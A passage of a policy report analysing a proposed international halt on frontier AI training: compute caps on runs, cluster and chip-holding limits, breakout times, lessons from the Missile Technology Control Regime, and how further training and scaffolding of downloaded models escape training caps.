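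The coalition can also make refusal more expensive. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions if those offers are not enough. In the example, sanctions that cost the last follower $25 billion would lower the least it could accept from $30 billion to $5 billion. Scher and colleagues expect these measures to bring nearly all other states into a coalition led by the United States and China. That is plausible for a country that depends on both for trade and chips, but the measures offer much less leverage over the United States or China.

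### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula measures the distance from published weights to released closed models, but companies also have private models that may be better. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* reports that the company obtained the results with "unreleased Claude models". *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that one paper describes new methods for attacking two of the standards with a quantum computer, while the other three support the security of such systems. The attack is far from practical, since it would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Still, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi,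 who reviewed the work before publication, called the result "deeply remarkable" and thought it came entirely from prompting Claude.

OpenAI has also held back capabilities. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that in early September an unreleased OpenAI system solved a mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. The company also limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing.

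We can't tell from these cases how many months ahead the private models are. If they were three months ahead, a state that relied on public weights would be seven months behind, or about 8.2 points by the formula instead of 4.7. A state whose government can use its companies' private models would then give up more by stopping. Its rivals should also be willing to offer more for its promise to stop, but the two sides would find it hard to agree on how much, because only that state would know what it was giving up.

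An index of general ability is also a poor measure of danger. Open-weight models trail by about four months on Epoch AI's general index but by six to seven months on its cyber index, as Barry found. Epoch AI found that they also trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind the best released model on the general index, but it scored less than half the average of the leading American models on ExploitBench.

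A few points can also separate failure from success. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-6 Astra scores a little over 166, but only Astra could take over AISI's hardened company network. The gap between them is about the same as the 4.7 points that a state supposedly gives up by relying on public models. It would be decisive for an intelligence agency that wanted to enter such a network, but would hardly matter to a ministry that wanted to summarise documents. A negotiator should therefore assess the particular capabilities that a state would lose, and use the index only as a rough guide to when they might arrive.

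Progress can also come in jumps, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experiment, and people can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, launched it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This like-for-like figure comes from a standard setup in which every model can carry forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

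Over the same six months, Epoch's trend line rose by only 7 points. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in frontier capability but did not claim that it matches general human intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much real work lacks. A state that relied on public models could go several months without an ability that its rivals had suddenly gained. A halt would prevent such surprises for every state, both good and bad, but the value of preventing them can't be estimated in advance from a trend line.

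The rate can also change. Epoch's trend for models without extended reasoning, which dominated until late 2024, was 6 points a year. Negotiators using that rate in June 2024 would have expected to forgo about 12 points in a two-year halt. The frontier actually rose by 32, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Individual models also stray from the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, about 6 points above the trend line, which is more than the 4.7 points the formula is meant to measure. A fixed payment would soon be unfair to one side, so the parties would need to review it about once a year.

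The formula also assumes that someone keeps training and publishing. If all publishers stopped while closed companies continued, the gap would grow by a month every month. After a year, a four-month gap would be 16 months, and the state that had given up its own training would be almost 19 points behind. This could happen without any treaty if Moonshot, Amazon and the others decided that publishing no longer paid. A follower could protect itself by reserving the right to resume training if the gap exceeded, say, 12 months. But it would have to keep its chips and skilled staff ready, and its neighbours might reasonably suspect that it was preparing to break the agreement.

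## Choosing between limits on training runs, clusters and chip holdings

A state that keeps its chips can resume frontier training soon after it leaves an agreement. Negotiators therefore must decide whether to limit what states do with their chips or how many chips they have. A run cap limits the total FLOP used in one training run. A cluster limit restricts how much computing power a state or company may connect in one place or network without monitoring. A holdings limit restricts the total number of AI chips a state or company may own.

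Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s in one data centre to run existing models for its customers. A run cap would let it keep its chips and customers but stop it from training a large new model. A cluster limit would also let it keep the chips if it declared the data centre and let inspectors in. A holdings limit of 10,000 chips would force it to give up nine-tenths of them, and it could then serve only about a tenth as many customers.

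### Where to set a run cap

The MIRI draft sorts new training runs by size. Developers may use up to 10²² FLOP without seeking approval. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the plan in advance and show the coalition's technical staff the training code and data. The run can start only after both American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, although Scher and colleagues allow the technical body to make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

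Existing laws set much higher thresholds and do not ban training above them. The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk, and gives their developers extra duties (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the MIRI draft with three other proposals from 2025 that would ban large runs. One, by Anthony Aguirre, appears in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. Ananthi Al Ramiah and Andrea Miotti led the other two.

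| Law or proposal | Duties, licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | none |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | none |

A ban on training runs above a compute threshold taken from existing law would stop very little. The European threshold would have allowed Kimi K2.5, and the Californian one would also have allowed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-5. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B and cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5.

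Legislators can accept a training-compute threshold that many models cross, because crossing it only creates work for developers and regulators. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If states banned training runs above that threshold, most of those models would never be built.

The MIRI ban sets its limit below the compute used to train several models that anyone can already download, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars, so the ban would affect many developers besides the largest companies.

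MIRI chose such a low number mainly because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. It also expected one or two years to pass before an agreement came into force, and methods to improve in the meantime. At the historical rate of improvement, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years after drafting would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of drafting, which is about twice the computation used for DeepSeek-R1. A ban set at the level of the best public models would therefore have permitted considerably better ones by the time it took effect.

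The obvious objection is that a state could not train a model equivalent to one its citizens can already download. The loss is usually small, because the downloaded model would do the same work. The loss is larger for a government that distrusts foreign weights or wants a model trained on its own language and records. Such a government would depend permanently on the models Chinese and American companies had published before the agreement, unless the technical body granted it an exception.

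### Whether FLOP is the right measure

States would ideally ban dangerous capabilities directly, but a developer would then have to train a model to find out whether the model was lawful. Developers can estimate how many operations (FLOP) a training run will use before they start it, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring the chips. A run's cost also rises roughly with its computation, so developers are unlikely to cross a high threshold by accident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* bases its case for thresholds on the historical pattern that models become more capable as developers train them with more data, parameters and computation.

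The researcher Sara Hooker criticized this reasoning in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes fast, and that training thresholds ignore what users gain by running a finished model for longer.

Later evidence supports much of her criticism. In a 2025 article written with policy staff from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o to reason. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4o's pre-training. Yet together with longer reasoning at inference, it raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI thinks the score would hardly have changed if OpenAI had spent the same computation on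 more pre-training. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training computation, so total training computation was a better guide to capability than it is now.

A simple total can also leave out much of the computation behind a model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. If inspectors counted only the small model's run, they would miss nearly all the computation its performance depended on. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by another model, and producing that text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget.

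Better counting rules can close some of these gaps. Keep the Future Human proposes counting the teacher's training in a distilled model's compute total, and the original model's training in a fine-tuned model's total. It would not count models that a developer trains and then discards, although the developer may have learned a lot from them. These rules suit the proposal's high cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could lawfully fine-tune Kimi K2.5, because the training compute inherited from the original model would already exceed the cap. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting further training of older models separately.

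Many later critics would keep training-compute thresholds but add other controls. Ansari calls the thresholds a useful first screen but notes that no existing regime imposes duties on inference. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ FLOP in one that reasons at length and tries repeatedly. Epoch AI also thinks compute can be used to identify which models deserve scrutiny, even if it can't be used to predict their exact capabilities.

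That defence is stronger for a law like the EU's than for a ban. Regulators who use FLOP to choose which models to examine can still examine a smaller one that causes concern. Under a treaty that permits every run below its limit, a developer could train a dangerous model and publish the weights before anyone objects. The MIRI draft reduces this danger by requiring monitoring of permitted runs above 10²² FLOP and allowing the technical body to pause them. It would also restrict research into better methods, which should make the amount of computation a more reliable indicator of capability. With those additions, a FLOP limit is good enough for a ban, but negotiators should expect to revise it.

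### What a cluster limit adds

A cluster limit covers work that a FLOP total may miss, because inspectors can count the chips at a site whether the owner uses them for pre-training, distillation or inference. Inspectors can also use the limit to identify which sites to watch. The MIRI draft would require states to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and open it to monitoring within 120 days. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have links between their servers that carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would exceed the limit. Owners could keep large data centres where they are and continue using them for permitted work, and the draft sets no maximum size for a monitored site.

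Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because so few would take a very long time to complete a forbidden run. At full speed, 16 H100s perform 16 × 990 trillion operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about 730 days. An H100 can perform twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, but running at half that higher speed is more realistic, and the chips would then take the same time. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so using 8-bit numbers wouldn't increase a developer's allowance.

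Restricting a developer to the small cluster does less to hinder further training of a downloaded model. At full speed, the cluster would reach the draft's separate cap of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, an ordinary length for a training project.

In April 2026 MIRI proposed adding a memory limit to the draft, so that states would also have to declare any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s would exceed the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a developer might divide a run among many sites, each too small to declare. The draft already prohibited this, but inspectors might not be able to prove that the sites were working together. MIRI estimates that the memory limit would nearly double the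 cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way.

Much inference would remain unmonitored. A hospital or a small company could run Qwen3-235B, for instance, because its roughly 235 GB of weights would fit well within the memory limit. Large services, which need thousands of chips, would have to operate under inspection.

MIRI's limit is far below the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how the order required companies to report data centres that had fast internal networks and could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That is the speed of about 101,000 H100s, over 6,000 times the MIRI limit. MIRI itself doubts that inspectors could reliably find clusters of 16 H100s.

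States could also set a ceiling on computing speed that applies even to monitored computing. Miotti's proposal includes a ceiling of 10¹⁹ operations a second, equal to about 10,000 H100s. Keep the Future Human would forbid any AI system from running faster than 10²⁰ operations a second, which would restrict inference as well. A ceiling on each site would slow the largest runs, but a state with many sites could connect them after leaving the agreement.

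### How quickly a state could break out

Breakout time depends mainly on how many chips a state still has when it leaves the agreement. The length of a training run equals its total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the developer achieves. The table assumes H100s working at 40% of full speed.

| H100s in use | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
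|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 70 hours | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A government with a monitored site of 100,000 H100s could expel the inspectors in the morning and complete a run at the MIRI limit by evening. The resulting model would probably be worse than several that the government could already have downloaded. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much more dangerous, because it would use about one and a half times the estimated training compute of GPT-5. Other states would have about a month to respond before that run finished.

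These figures cover only the computation. A developer also has to collect data, test the code and refine the finished model, which could add months. But a state that planned to leave the agreement could do much of this work beforehand, because it requires few chips. A state could also need less computation than the table assumes if it started from public weights or used better methods discovered while the agreement was in force.

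A state that keeps its large inference sites can resume frontier training almost as soon as it leaves the agreement, so a run cap restrains it mainly while it chooses to comply. The cap is still useful because it prevents overt progress while the agreement lasts, and if a state expelled inspectors, everyone would be warned that the agreement was about to end.

A cluster limit adds to that warning because other states know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues note that governments can more easily monitor and, if necessary, disable chips concentrated in known places. Koopmanschap and Barten add that an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point. But once a state has expelled the inspectors, it controls the switch, and its rivals would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or force. A month is little time for sanctions to work. If the other parties are unwilling to threaten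 anything stronger, a run cap and a cluster limit give them little protection against a state that leaves openly.

### What a holdings limit would cost

A holdings limit can lengthen breakout from weeks to years, but only if states give up nearly all their chips. A state limited to about 8,000 H100s would need a full year to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of full speed. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million of them to China, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If the Chinese chips are about as fast as H100s, China would have to give up more than 99% of them, and the United States would have to give up an even larger share of its own.

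Smaller cuts would achieve little. If China could use all 1.12 million chips in one run, it would need about 2.6 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. With half as many chips, it would need about 5.2 days. The same cut would halve the inference that Chinese hospitals, companies and ministries could run, including on models that the agreement permits. Each further doubling of breakout time would halve inference capacity again, because the chips that serve customers could also train a model.

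Compliance with a holdings limit is simple to define. Inspectors can count chips repeatedly, but to check a training run they have to establish what it did over days or months. States would need to set the limit in H100-equivalents, or an owner could get around it by replacing old chips with the same number of faster ones. They would also need to monitor chip factories, which Koopmanschap and Barten think is feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Any chips a state hid before the first count would remain a problem, and they would become more valuable once everyone else had given up theirs.

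Arms control treaties offer precedents for both holdings limits and run caps. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty resembles a holdings limit. The United States and four other naval powers agreed to limit the displacement of their warships, which required them to scrap dozens of capital ships. They exchanged inventories of these ships and promised to notify each other when they replaced one. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is closer to a run cap. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, which made it harder to develop larger warheads but let both countries keep the weapons they had.

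Scher and colleagues use these treaties to show that governments can agree on numerical limits, even ones below what they already possess, but caution that precedent does not prove such limits will work. Training runs differ considerably from what those treaties limited. A navy that had scrapped a battleship needed years to build another, whereas a state under a cap on training runs would still have its data centres. Other countries can record the seismic waves from a large underground explosion, but a training run looks from outside much like any other heavy use of a data centre.

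States would give up less under a freeze on total chip holdings than under a cut, because they would keep their current inference capacity. A freeze would not lengthen breakout time, but it would prevent purchases of more and faster chips from shortening it further. Countries with few chips today would lose the most, so they would probably demand an exception or guaranteed access to other countries' data centres.

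Chip design might eventually offer a better compromise. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit how many can work together. A data centre built from small, separate groups of these chips could still serve millions of users but would be poorly suited to a large training run. A state that left the agreement would have to defeat the controls or replace the chips before it could start one. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since.

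Until such chips exist, the most practical combination is a cap on training runs, inspection of all large clusters and a freeze on chip holdings. This would preserve nearly all present uses of AI, but the parties would have only weeks to react if a major state left the agreement. Governments that consider this too short would have to accept cuts of well over nine-tenths in their chip holdings, and they would lose inference on models that their rivals could still download.

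## Missile export thresholds as a pattern for AI limits

A cap on training runs limits one quantity, but users can improve a finished model's performance in other ways, such as letting it reason for longer. Governments faced a similar problem when they tried to slow the spread of missiles, because a missile flies further with a lighter warhead. In 1987 the United States and six other countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members, now 35, voluntarily restrict their exports of missiles and missile technology. Its rules combine a simple numerical threshold with instructions for judging systems that appear to fall below it.

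### The line at 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The strictest rules cover Category I, which includes any rocket or drone able to carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and major parts such as complete rocket stages. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, whatever the buyer wants them for. A member may make a rare exception if the buyer's government gives binding assurances and the exporting government takes responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. Members may not export factories for Category I items at all.

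Category II is looser. It covers parts and materials that also have civilian uses, such as engines, propellants and navigation equipment, along with complete systems that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload. The regime itself issues no licences, and each government decides case by case whether to allow these exports. To keep members from profiting when another refuses an export, they have agreed to refuse it too.

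The two numbers began as rough estimates. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, quotes Richard Speier's history of the negotiations. In June 1983 a Pentagon working group wanted to define a missile that could carry a nuclear weapon. A staff member at a weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group took the range from a map of Korea, the smallest theatre in which it expected such missiles to spread. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) instead traces the range to the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history, which had a range of 300 km.

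On either account, the threshold corresponds to a specific danger, a crude nuclear warhead used in a regional war. Negotiators have no equivalent danger point on which to base a FLOP limit.

### Trading payload for range

A state could evade the export threshold by advertising a missile with a heavy warhead and a short range. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) prevents this by defining range as the furthest the design can fly with full tanks on the best trajectory, regardless of any operating restrictions. Members must also consider whether a buyer could trade payload for range.

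China and the United States disagreed over whether this rule covered China's M-11 missile. The M-11 reportedly flew 280 km with an 800 kg payload, so China argued that it fell below the 300 km limit. The United States replied that it would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload. A ballistic missile's range rises roughly with the square of its speed when the engine stops, so the M-11 needed only about 3.5% more speed to reach 300 km. According to CSIS's *DF-11*, the missile weighs 3,800 kg at launch. Cutting the payload of a missile that size by 300 kg should increase its final speed by much more than 3.5%.

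The United States imposed sanctions in August 1993 over China's sales of M-11 missile parts to Pakistan, and agreed to lift them in October 1994 when China accepted the American reading of which missiles the export ban covered. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) defines the test, called inherent capability. A missile is banned if it can generate enough energy to carry 500 kg at least 300 km, whatever range and payload its maker has demonstrated or advertised. Wolfsthal notes that Chinese officials never admitted that the M-11 met this definition.

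China later offered another missile, the M20, for export, with an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just under both limits. CSIS's *DF-12 / M20* gives a range of over 400 km for the versions built for China's own forces. Any numerical limit gives designers a reason to build products just below it.

AI developers could make a similar exchange. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP. In the developer's tests, the model gets one short attempt at breaking into a protected network and fails. A customer then lets it reason for hours and try a hundred times, and it succeeds as often as a model trained above the cap. The training run was lawful, but the model has the capability that the cap was supposed to prevent. If the treaty included a rule on inherent capability, inspectors would have to test the model at the most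 favourable settings they could find rather than the developer's.

AI inspectors would have a harder job than missile analysts. An engineer can calculate from a missile's design how far it will fly with a lighter payload, but nobody has an equally reliable formula for what a model will do with more inference. Users may also find better ways to run the model after the inspection.

### Space launchers, old missiles and drones

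A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, so the annex lists space launchers in Category I alongside ballistic missiles. The guidelines are not meant to impede national space programmes, as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. In practice this exempts very little from the controls, because the two kinds of rocket share so much technology.

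Wilson and Swope (2025) argue in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* that the United States turned the presumption of denial into a policy of denial. The United States also declined to encourage launcher programmes begun after 1987, even in other member countries. They say no other country read the rules so strictly, and that the policy pushed allies, including South Korea, towards Russian suppliers. In January 2025 the Biden administration allowed officials to consider launcher exports to selected partners case by case. The technical body in the MIRI draft would face similar disputes if it granted exceptions for medical technology or self-driving cars, because a large training run for a permitted purpose can also teach a developer how to build a more general model.

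The regime did better with missiles that were already widespread. According to CSIS, the Scud was the only widely held missile above the threshold in 1987. Members could not take back the Scuds the Soviet Union had sold, but they could make it harder for the owners to build better missiles. CSIS credits the controls with raising costs, slowing progress and helping to end a few programmes. It attributes this success partly to Western countries' technological lead at the time. Iran and North Korea eventually learned enough to supply missiles themselves, including to Russia.

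Large drones caused the most trouble. The annex puts a big reconnaissance drone in the same category as a cruise missile, and by the 2010s many countries wanted such drones for ordinary military use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes how the United States began proposing looser rules to the other members in 2017 and repeatedly revised its proposal in response to their objections. The members decide by consensus, but on 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced, without waiting for their agreement, that it would treat some Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km an hour. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, notes that American arms manufacturers had lobbied for years for easier exports.

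The Biden administration kept that policy. On 15 September 2025, the State Department under the second Trump administration went further, saying it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to avoid ceding the market to Turkey and China.

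Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could make it easier to justify loosening them for missiles. CSIS would welcome that, arguing that American restraint helped foreign manufacturers grow and pointing out that Ukraine was flying Turkish drones when Russia invaded in February 2022. The regime's threshold stayed at 300 km and 500 kg throughout, but one member changed what it applied to. A party to an AI agreement could likewise leave the FLOP cap alone and decide that, say, models for cyber defence did not count. To prevent that, the agreement would have to let a body other than the parties decide which models the cap covers.

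### South Korea's limits on its own missiles

The MTCR restricts exports but leaves members free to build their own missiles. South Korea accepted a stricter limit, so its experience is closer to what an AI agreement would require. In 1979 it agreed to build no missile with a range above 180 km or a payload above 500 kg in return for American technology for its missile programme, according to Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021). South Korea had ended a nuclear weapons programme a few years earlier, and the United States wanted to ensure that it could not build a missile to deliver a nuclear weapon.

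The two governments loosened the limits in steps, which the Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) traces up to 2020.

| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg at full range |
| 2017 | 800 km | none |
| 2021 | none | none |

Defense News dates the second step to 1997, but the 2001 date matches South Korea's entry into the MTCR, which NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview* describes as a condition of the new limits. In July 2020 the United States also let South Korea use solid fuel in space launchers without restriction. Presidents Moon Jae-in and Joe Biden announced the end of the remaining limits on 21 May 2021.

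The 2017 change shows why a limit on missile range also needs a limit on payload. South Korea still could not build a missile with an official range above 800 km, but it could now build one powerful enough to carry a very heavy warhead that far. In 2020 it tested the Hyunmoo-4, which reportedly has a payload of 2,000 kg. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that the missile would fly more than 1,000 km with half that payload, so removing the payload limit had largely removed the range limit too. An AI agreement that capped training but not inference would have the same weakness from the start.

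The limits lasted 42 years, longer than most arms control treaties, but South Korea depended on the United States for its defence. Its rival, North Korea, had accepted no such limits, though it had not yet flown its first Scud when the limits began in 1979. South Korea won the 2012 increase after North Korea sank one of its warships and shelled one of its islands, and the 2017 change came as North Korea's missiles were improving rapidly. A state that had given up frontier training would probably ask for similar relief if a country outside the agreement kept publishing better models.

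### What states received for restraint

Some states gave up whole programmes. Argentina abandoned its Condor II ballistic missile in the early 1990s and joined the MTCR in 1993. South Africa, where CSIS says the regime helped to end a missile programme, joined in 1995. Membership was part of the reward, since it brought a say in the rules and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, international legitimacy.

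China never joined the MTCR, and the United States had to bargain for its restraint several times. In 1991 and 1992 China promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines, mainly to get American sanctions lifted, but then sent M-11 missile parts to Pakistan. It promised again in October 1994. Two years later, the New York Times (1996) reported that China had supplied M-11s to Pakistan and was helping it make more.

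The third bargain, on 21 November 2000, was more specific. China promised not to help any country develop missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, and said it would publish a list of items that needed an export licence. Scoblic (2000) reports in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* that, in exchange, the United States waived sanctions for past Chinese help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran and resumed licensing American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets.

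Neither side got quite what it expected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, new sanctions over weapons proliferation stopped satellite exports to China from September 2001, ten months after the deal. China published its export controls in August 2002, but American officials doubted that it enforced them. In September 2003 the United States imposed further missile sanctions on NORINCO, a Chinese arms company, which blocked satellite exports for two more years (Congressional Research Service, 2004). The deal produced a published control list that inspectors or other governments could compare with actual exports, but the exchange was not steady, because each side could stop doing its part whenever it judged that the other had cheated.

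Wolfsthal thinks China may have sent the M-11 parts to Pakistan partly to put pressure on Washington over its 1992 decision to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. The MTCR exempts manned aircraft, which worried China much more than missiles did. An AI agreement that restricted only the publication of weights could cause similar resentment, because it would affect Chinese companies most and leave closed American models unrestricted.

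### What an AI agreement could copy

Negotiators could copy the missile regime's simple numerical thresholds and its rule on inherent capability almost directly. They could also copy its split between short guidelines, which rarely change, and a technical annex that experts amend. The March 2024 edition of the annex, for example, marks only one changed entry, on a type of steel.

An AI agreement should not copy the missile regime's rule that members must approve threshold changes by consensus. Consensus is tolerable for missiles because the weight of a crude nuclear warhead changes slowly. At the historical rate of improvement in AI training, a computation cap left unchanged for five years would permit models that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. Under consensus, any one member could block a lower cap. A cap that fell automatically each year unless the parties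 voted to keep it would avoid this.

The regime is a poor guide to whether leading states would accept limits on themselves. Its founders gave up some sales but kept their own missiles, and the United States has supplied Trident missiles to the United Kingdom. An AI agreement would ask the United States and China to stop building the most capable systems for their own use, which is a much larger concession.

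Models are also much easier to copy than missiles. The Pentagon group that chose the thresholds wanted to stop the sale of complete missiles so that a buyer would have to assemble one from small pieces, which is slow and difficult. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a complete copy at once. The annex exempts basic scientific research and technology "in the public domain", which it defines as anything available without restrictions on passing it on. Many open-weight models would fall under the public-domain exemption as soon as their developers published them.

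Chips resemble missile parts much more closely than model weights do, because a seller has to ship them. Export licensing modeled on the MTCR could therefore work for chips, and perhaps for closed weights that a company wants to transfer to a foreign partner. For open weights, the parties would have to treat publication as an export to every country at once, and decide whether to allow it before the developer released the files.

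## Counting reinforcement learning and scaffolding on downloaded models

A developer who downloads an open-weight model gets the benefit of its pre-training. A cap on new training runs can't limit that computation, because it took place before the agreement. The developer can then train the model further, or leave the weights unchanged and improve the software around them.

Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, has done this on a large scale. In March 2026, after users noticed references to Kimi, it confirmed that it had built its new coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2. If Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10²⁵. That is 17 times the MIRI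 draft's limit on new runs and 170 times its separate limit on further training of older models.

### How developers improve a downloaded model

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common method in which the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. The training software scores each attempt and subtracts the group's average score. It then adjusts the weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A rule on reinforcement learning should count the operations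 that generate the attempts as well as those that update the weights.

In distillation, the developer sends the stronger model, or teacher, many questions, discards the wrong answers and trains the weaker model, or student, to reproduce the rest. A developer who holds the teacher's weights can also train the student to copy the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word. The teacher may be a closed model that the public can pay to use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI notes that distillation uses computation to train the teacher, generate its outputs and train the student.

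A developer can also resume pre-training on new material. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then on worked examples of coding tasks before starting reinforcement learning. Cursor tested three amounts of this extra pre-training on a smaller model and found that it improved the results of later reinforcement learning. A treaty that limited only reinforcement learning would therefore still let developers strengthen the model beforehand.

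Scaffolding is software that runs around a model and leaves its weights unchanged. It can let the model run code, search the web and keep notes, or start several copies and select the best answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gets much of its ability this way. Neither scaffolding nor longer reasoning adds to the model's training FLOP, so a training cap does not limit them.

### What reinforcement learning has added

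DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an early example of how much reinforcement learning can improve a finished base model. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach its own base model, DeepSeek-V3, to reason. Epoch AI reports that the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps.

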